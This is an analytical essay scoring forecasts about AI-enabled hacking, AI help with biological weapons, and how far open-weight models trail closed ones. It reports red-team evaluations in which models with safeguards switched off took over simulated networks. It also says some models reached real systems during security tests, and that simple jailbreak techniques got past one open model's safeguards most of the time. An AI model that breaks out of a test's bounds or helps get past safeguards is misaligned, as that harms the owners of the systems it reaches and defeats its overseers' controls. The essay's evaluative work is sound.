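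The NCSC explicitly assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years, and advised keeping that assumption under review because a breakthrough could greatly affect the creation of malware. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as one that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. No such system had appeared by January 2026, so the assumption held and the forecasts can be scored.

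### What changed in 2026

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

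AISI also builds simulated company networks and lets models try to attack them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which is small and weakly defended. AISI later found that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second network, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. In these exercises the attacker started inside the network.

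The next network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI planted no weakness for the models to find, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

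The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public would not get the same help. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and AISI had disabled one standard security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, the network lacked the old, neglected equipment that makes many real companies easier to attack, and AISI thought a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

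Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is less alarming. The security company found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. It averaged 52% on challenges that tested whether it could avoid detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That weakness would matter much more in a company whose security staff were watching than it did in Zero Energy.

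The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI can now replace skilled hackers against any target, but the models did plan and carry out a whole attack on a well-secured network from a stated goal, which is much of what "fully automate" seems to mean. This is also close to one of the ways a model can reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which is to devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", and AISI considered its results consistent with that rating.

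The reassuring British forecast was correct at its deadline of 31 December 2025 but badly out of date eleven months later. The officials cannot be blamed for what happened after their deadline, but a minister who read "unlikely by 2025" in 2023 could easily have taken it to mean "not for a long time". Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute itself had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

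Criminals changed their methods more slowly than AI models improved. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, partly because AI was helping them find flaws. But Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of September, nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The most striking intrusions of the summer happened by accident, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means.

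According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts at the start of November had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws vendors were uncovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true if attackers were switching to AI without yet attacking more often, though the NCSC may also have received more reports in those three weeks.

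*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were combining freely available testing software with cheap open-weight models, which AISI has found to be less than a year behind the best models on hacking tasks. The NCSC emphasised that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. This fits the government's 2023 judgement that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. That judgement has held up better than the government's forecast about automation. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 still began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

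### The NCSC's later forecasts

The NCSC updated its forecasts in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", and added that skilled people would need to stay involved. The government had given the same probability, 25 to 35%, for 2025, so the new forecast moved the date two years later.

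There was some reason to do so, because AI had not automated hacking by then and AISI's later tests suggest that in mid-2025 models could handle only about an hour of expert work. If that length doubled every eight months, it would reach about five hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 14 hours. The NCSC's forecast was reasonable if progress continued at the slower rate, but the rate was changing.

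If "development" includes a demonstration on a simulated network, Zero Energy already qualifies and the forecast scores 0.49. If it requires a real attack on a defended organisation, the forecast stays open until the end of 2027. The first reading fits the word better, but the second is closer to what readers of a threat assessment care about. Under either reading, the remark about skilled people staying involved now looks weak, since nobody helped the models in any of their successful runs.

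The NCSC did hedge in May 2025, writing that AI was changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely", which means a 55 to 75% chance on the yardstick. Nobody can score that statement because it does not define a surprise, but it was a useful warning that the assessment's other probabilities could go out of date quickly, and they did. The NCSC titled its response to AISI's results *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

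The NCSC's newest forecasts look ahead to 2028, as does a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). In its annual review of November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

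These forecasts are far bolder than those of 2023 and 2024, and each will score about 0.02 if it comes true and 0.72 if it does not. They may be hard to resolve because victims and investigators often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI to write a program. If most programmers, including criminal ones, use AI assistants by 2028, almost any malware could count as "AI-powered", and the first forecast would come true after an attack no worse than those of 2023.

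## Help with biological weapons

People who say that AI helps with biological weapons may mean that a model can answer questions as well as an expert, that a beginner does better in a laboratory with the model than without it, or that an attack becomes more likely. Researchers can test a model's answers with an exam, but testing whether it helps beginners takes an experiment with real people and real equipment. Nobody can directly test whether it makes an attack more likely, because that also depends on how many people want to carry one out and how hard they try.

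### The forecast to the Senate

The best-known dated forecast is in Amodei's written testimony to the Senate in July 2023. He said that some steps towards biological harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply this knowledge, and found that they supplied some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces".

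The spoken version, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, omits the condition and ends instead with AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". It sounds much more like a forecast about attacks than the written version, which is mainly about what models would know.

The forecast of a "substantial risk" has no number attached, so it would be hard to call wrong even if nothing had happened. Its condition, that models lack guardrails, matters less than it seems to, because researchers can test models with their safeguards switched off.

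### Two cautious studies from early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and for its logistics. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a plan with 9 for biology and 1 for logistics would get 3, instead of the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

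The chatbots made no statistically significant difference. The comparison group had only four teams, so the exercise could have detected only a very large effect. The researchers thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet to answer written questions, while the other half could use only the internet. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift". The biologists used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may be due to that version rather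 than their training.

Both results were fair descriptions of how much 2023 models helped people working on paper, beyond what the internet already offered. Neither study put anyone in a laboratory or measured the chance of an attack. Walsh (2024) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND's researchers had tested only planning, so they may have overstated their result when they concluded that language models did not increase the risk of an attack. The researchers did write that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and they advised continued monitoring.

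That advice was sound, because the finding was out of date within two years. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes similar trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan. Those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the improvement fits what independent researchers were finding on biology exams.

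### What the models knew

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

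Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. The superforecasters of 2022 had also expected slower progress on mathematics and general knowledge tests than occurred.

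Amodei's forecast therefore came true more than a year before its deadline, if it meant that models would know what experts know. The models of mid-2025 did not justify the stronger claim of "all the missing pieces," because they still made serious mistakes when beginners asked them for help.

Taken literally, the survey implies that the risk of an epidemic in 2028 rose fivefold when o3 passed the test. Forecasters do not seem to have believed this. Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a very similar question about 2028 for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The experts in the earlier survey may have assumed that any AI able to pass the test would be far more useful in other ways than o3 was.

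Their other answers also suggest that the 1.5% was a rough guess. They put the risk lower, at 1.25%, if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which is much more alarming than a good exam result. They expected the risk to fall back to 0.4% with safeguards that are hard to get around and a legal duty for synthetic DNA companies to check their customers and orders.

### What beginners could do in the laboratory

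*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far on whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

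The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
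| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But they expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

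One of the forecasters' two errors was to overestimate how well people would do without AI. This error has nothing to do with AI and could easily come from small misjudgements about each task. If a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%, which is close to the forecast for the group without AI. If the chance for each task is 40%, the result is 6.4%, which is close to that group's actual rate.

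The later panel also overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory, even though an earlier panel had underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test. Both errors were possible because on the test the model gets a clear question written by an expert, while a beginner in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. The later panel could also have known that AI was beating virologists on the test, and some of its forecasters probably took this as a sign that it would be a good laboratory assistant.

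The trial provides some evidence for this explanation. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, the models often gave them wrong ones. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI would help.

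Beginners do much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level on such tasks with the help of a language model.

Biologists disagree about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. They pointed to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and showed that three models from 2024 could give accurate instructions for producing a live virus. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person. But they tested this only by talking to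 the models, and nobody followed the instructions. One bomb-maker's success is also weak evidence of how many others would fail.

The results of the trial partly support each side. Growing cells was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher, but 55% of the people without AI managed it. In 2024 Anthropic had run a much smaller laboratory experiment with eight people, who also did surprisingly well at basic tasks, with or without AI. Most people in the larger trial failed at assembling DNA and at producing the virus. Factual errors by the models caused some of the difficulty in the DNA task, and better models could fix those errors.

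### What the trial cannot show about newer models

The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

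The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of people without it, and they succeeded about six days earlier. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, although Amodei did not define success in the same way.

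The larger problem is that participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Models have improved a lot since then, and so have the tools built around them, including systems designed for biology that make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They gave participants only four hours of training in using AI, and a persistent person could spend months learning.

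The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, which a beginner working in secret would have to find and pay for, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one process. The trial therefore doesn't give a clear upper or lower limit for what a determined beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

Forecasters expect little change. After learning the results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of the people with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters had just guessed too high and may have overcorrected, and because better models would fix some of the mistakes that held participants back. The trial ended eleven months before Amodei's deadline of July 2026, so nobody can say whether his forecast was right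 about beginners in the laboratory until somebody repeats the trial.

### Whether an attack became more likely

The claim about attacks cannot be scored. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that people had already used language models in attacks, "just not with biology". But the absence of a biological attack is very weak evidence, because even forecasters who worry about such attacks expect them to be rare. If the risk of a large human-caused epidemic were 1.5% a year, the chance of three years without one would be about 96%.

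There is some historical evidence that lack of skill has prevented attacks. Mouton and colleagues cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to use a bacterial toxin and failed because its members did not understand the bacterium. In 1995 the cult killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead. Amodei argues that people able to make a biological weapon, such as a virologist with a good career, rarely want to, and that AI could give the ability to people who do. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early studies, counters that access to knowledge is only one of the steps needed for an attack.

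Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people AI would help most may never attempt an attack. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and might require months of patient work. He would bet against an attack as soon as one became widely possible, but he considers the risk serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

Forecasters saw the trial as somewhat relevant to this risk. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, they would raise the estimate to 0.7%, roughly double their original figure, which suggests they see skill as one obstacle among several.

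### How Anthropic set its thresholds

Companies have to decide how to protect a model before they release it, and cannot wait for this evidence. By July 2025, every published safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's review. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. It first used a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help someone with a basic scientific education make a weapon, although it had not shown that the model could.

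RAND's researchers had started from the opposite assumption, that chatbots make no difference unless an experiment shows one. The starting assumption matters a lot when experiments are small. The trial with beginners found no significant effect but could not rule out a doubling of success, so it would not have justified removing Anthropic's protections. OpenAI had already warned in its 2024 study against relying on statistical significance alone. It had also tried a fixed threshold, treating an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a cause for concern, but the number of people who reached it did not rise significantly with GPT-4.

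The main protection is a classifier, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks material related to biological weapons. In some models it accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Anthropic kept these protections for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Some other companies also use classifiers, but Amodei noted in January 2026 that nothing required them to, and worried that companies would drop them to save money.

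Amodei also wrote then that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree other than biology through the whole process of making a weapon. In June 2026, a month before his original deadline, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the dangers of AI hacking had arrived and that biological risks "may soon follow". By his own account, the most serious version of his 2023 forecast had not quite come true.

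Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for existing and novel chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, for existing weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

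## Open-weight models

Anthropic can block its models' answers about biological weapons because the models run on servers that it controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. Protections like Anthropic's therefore work only until someone releases an open model with the same abilities, and in 2023 and 2024 people disagreed widely about how soon that would happen.

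Most predictions about open-weight models concerned whether they would "catch up", which could mean matching the best closed models, trailing them by a steady number of months, or becoming good enough for most work. Open models have rarely matched the frontier. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model for about seven weeks in 2024, from its release until OpenAI released o1-mini. Since then, open models have mostly been some months behind, which Lambert (2026) describes as "perpetual catch-up" in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*.

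Whether open models are good enough depends on the task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its fortune, whereas no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as data analysis. No model, open or closed, reliably met Epoch AI's standards.

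Price also matters when choosing a model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two similar models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time, and found that the open GLM-5.2 cost about $6 a task and Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 about $15. A programmer who checks every change may be happy with the cheaper model, but a firm that wants to leave a model running unsupervised probably won't be.

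### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, based on scores on its Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date.

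Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI tested whether a closed model was "clearly better" by resampling the test results many times and recalculating the index each time. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule favors open models. Epoch AI says the average lag would have been six months if it had required the open model to have the higher score.

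For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind by the strict rule. Under the 5% rule, the two may count as level, because their error ranges overlap widely. The lag would then be measured from the release of the next closed model that was clearly better. If that was one of the stronger models of early February, Kimi was only about two and a half months behind at release.

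Open models were 8 points behind the frontier on average in early 2026, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year. By this measure, the lag was about seven months, which is closer to the strict estimate than to the published one.

Epoch AI put the lag of open models at about a year in 2024, three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Most of the drop from a year to three months must come from a change in method, because the October figure is an average going back to January 2023 and so covers much of the same period as the 2024 estimate. In 2024 Epoch AI compared models on separate tests and on training compute, and in 2025 it used the index and counted near-ties as ties. The later rise from three months to four is well within the error range of the October estimate, 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI had changed its method again in between.

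Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 tests and measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

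| Published | Measured by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI | Separate tests and training compute | About a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, early 2026 | 4 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
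| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Hacking tests | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |

*How far behind are open models* finds that open models' lag is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Developers can train their models on the questions in a public test, on purpose or by accident, and the makers of open models seem to do this more. Lambert thinks Chinese companies focus on benchmarks slightly more than the leading American ones because they want to be seen as close behind, though he says it would be naive to attribute their success to this. Some of the gap on private tests may not be real, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faults can lower the scores.

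AISI had found that open models lagged closed ones by six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so its July result showed them getting closer. It warned against using that result to predict whether open models would match the big jumps that closed models had made in April. By October they had partly matched them. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and its GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then the best closed models had reached 171.

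The estimated lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 more days had passed. Trend lines can mislead as well. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a line through Artificial Analysis's main index to project that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the result seriously, because the average lag across 18 of the company's tests had been flat at just under five months.

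All these figures exclude models that developers have not released to the public, so they probably understate the closed companies' lead. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, but released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone only in June. Raschka measures the lag of Amazon's open model Ergo from the release of Fable 5 and gets 177 days, or about six months. Measured from Mythos Preview, the lag would be about eight months. The longer figure applies to the organisations that used Mythos Preview early to find flaws in their software, and the shorter one to everyone else.

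### The Google memo

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. Meta's LLaMA weights had leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists were already adapting the model cheaply and running it on laptops. The memo argued that open models were closing the gap very fast, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

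The memo's prediction was wrong about business. It gave no deadline, but three and a half years is a fair test, and by late August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $105 billion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on Artificial Analysis's main index were closed and the next four were open.

The memo was more accurate about technology, since no ability has stayed exclusive to closed models for long. Lambert writes that the leading companies have to keep redefining the frontier. He thinks that if further gains in coding stop mattering, much of their revenue could depend on customer relationships, inertia and better products. So far, customers have paid a great deal for models that are a few months ahead, which the memo did not foresee.

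### The British judgement

In October 2023 British officials judged it "highly unlikely", a 10 to 20% chance, that open models would lead by 2025. Open models were still behind late in 2025, when DeepSeek-V3.2, among the strongest of them, scored 146.5 on the Capabilities Index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7. The forecast's Brier score is 0.02.

The officials' forecast that closed models would stay ahead was an easy one, because closed models already led. It was also not very useful to a minister worried about misuse. An open model can be dangerous without being the best in the world, so the minister would want to know how many months after a closed model an open one would have the same abilities.

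### Aschenbrenner's claim that open models would fade

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner argued that open models had kept up because the leading companies used to publish their methods. He predicted that open models would find it much harder to compete now that those companies kept their best ideas secret. This supported his larger argument that America could hold a lasting lead if its laboratories guarded their secrets and weights.

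He gave no date, but he was writing about the next few years, and as of December 2026 the claim has failed. In Raschka's figures, which use the same method for both dates, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Open models also became much more useful in between.

The simplest reply from Aschenbrenner's defenders, that the best model has always been closed, is true. But it was equally true when he wrote, so it cannot show that open models faded.

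The private tests support his claim better. On them, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown to eight to ten months. If it keeps growing, he may prove right about the direction. But he made the claim before that low point, so the growth since then may only have returned the gap to its mid-2024 size. The scores from 2023 and 2024 are also less reliable, because developers reported some of them themselves.

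Others point out that investors have put enormous sums into closed companies, which they would hardly do if open models could replace them. This is a good argument against the Google memo, but it gives less support to Aschenbrenner, whose prediction depended on secrecy keeping abilities away from rival countries. A company can make a fortune from a three-month lead even if everyone else has the same abilities three months later.

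A last reply is that open developers trained their models partly on the answers of closed ones, a technique called distillation, and might fall behind if the closed companies managed to stop it. Lambert thinks it matters more that leading American companies pay huge sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and that trailing companies later buy the same environments at a steep discount. If he is right, stopping distillation would widen the gap less than people expect. He still expects open models to struggle as the frontier moves to fields like law and accounting, where there is less public data to train on.

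The copying argument also considerably weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that secrets, once guarded, would stay in America. If rivals can learn what they need from a product on sale to the public, guarding the laboratory is not enough. "Failed" therefore seems the right grade for now, though a lag of well over a year would be a reason to change it.

### The expectation that Meta would supply them

Many people in Washington assumed that the leading open models would be American. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, gave seven examples of developers that had released weights. Five were American, including Meta, which was listed first, and none was Chinese. That month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that he expected the company's Llama models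 to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025.

That prediction failed by a wide margin. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its Maverick version scored 133.5 on the Capabilities Index as Epoch AI then calculated it. A DeepSeek model released in March scored 136.2, and OpenAI's o3, also released in April, scored 144.2. A year later Meta's new model, Muse Spark, did much better, but Meta did not publish its weights.

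The broader expectation about American firms was also wrong. *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with only Chinese open models and got nearly the same results for dates from July 2024 onward, but a notably larger gap for earlier dates. Chinese companies therefore took the lead among open models roughly when Llama 3.1 was released.

American companies still released some model weights. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but it scored 140.8, against 150 for the closed GPT-5 that OpenAI released two days later. Amazon's Ergo became the best American open model on 1 December 2026, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

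### Whether releasing weights is dangerous

Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that for some very capable models likely to arrive soon, the risks of releasing the weights might outweigh the benefits. A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have copies, and users can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Anderljung and colleagues had similarly cited the spread of models that summer as one reason for special rules.

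Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that such arguments often left out marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Estimating it requires naming a specific threat, finding out how much of that harm happens without open models and how well existing defences work, and then showing what open models add and how hard it would be to defend against the addition. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and concluded that the research was not good enough to estimate the marginal risk.

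The estimated risk that an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 people try to break into a company. Ten succeed with ordinary tools, 15 with a closed model that refuses most harmful requests, and 40 with an open model that refuses nothing. The open model adds 30 successes compared with ordinary tools and 25 compared with the closed model. If a slightly better open model then raises the total to 44, it adds only four compared with the previous open model. A government that compared each new release only with the last one could judge every release harmless while break-ins rose to more than four times their original number.

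NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) adopted the idea of marginal risk, the risk that open-weight models add beyond existing technologies, and counted closed models among those technologies. President Biden's 2023 executive order had asked for the report, and NTIA received 332 public comments. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones.

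NTIA's *Recommendations* advised the government to monitor each risk by choosing indicators and setting a threshold for each one, and to consider acting when a threshold was crossed. It also advised officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model gaining it. Restrictions work best before an open model has an ability, because the ability may be impossible to remove afterwards.

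The advice was reasonable in 2024, when the cautious studies of hacking, biology and elections had found little. But NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. It also noted that restrictions would depend on other countries agreeing. This became a much more serious problem once the best open models were Chinese, because the US government could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

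Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed how little time a government can have to assess an open-weight model before its release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, about three weeks after the planned release, when the government could still warn people about the model but could no longer stop them from getting it.

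### What harm has followed

The clearest harm is sexual abuse images, because offenders can run open image models on their own computers, where no company can see what they make. The damage from hacking is harder to measure because, although the NCSC has seen attackers use cheap open-weight models, nobody has shown how many of the attacks would have failed without the models. There is no public case of a biological attack that used an open model.

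Most of the other evidence concerns what open models could do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they have an interest in this result, but AISI had already found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of earlier open models.

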